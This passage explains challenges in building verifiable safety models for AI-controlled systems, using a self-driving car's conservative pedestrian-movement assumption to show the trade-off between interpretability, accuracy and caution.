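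The model still needs a detector to get its starting values from the camera, and that detector needs its own share of the error budget. Another problem is accuracy, which Dalrymple and colleagues expect to be one of the main challenges for programs written by language models. They doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both easy to interpret and highly accurate, and suggest letting the model allow a set of possible behaviours. For example, a car's model might assume that a pedestrian can move in any direction at up to 3 metres a second. Experts can check that assumption, and few pedestrians will break it, but a car that has to be safe under it will drive very slowly past a crowded pavement.
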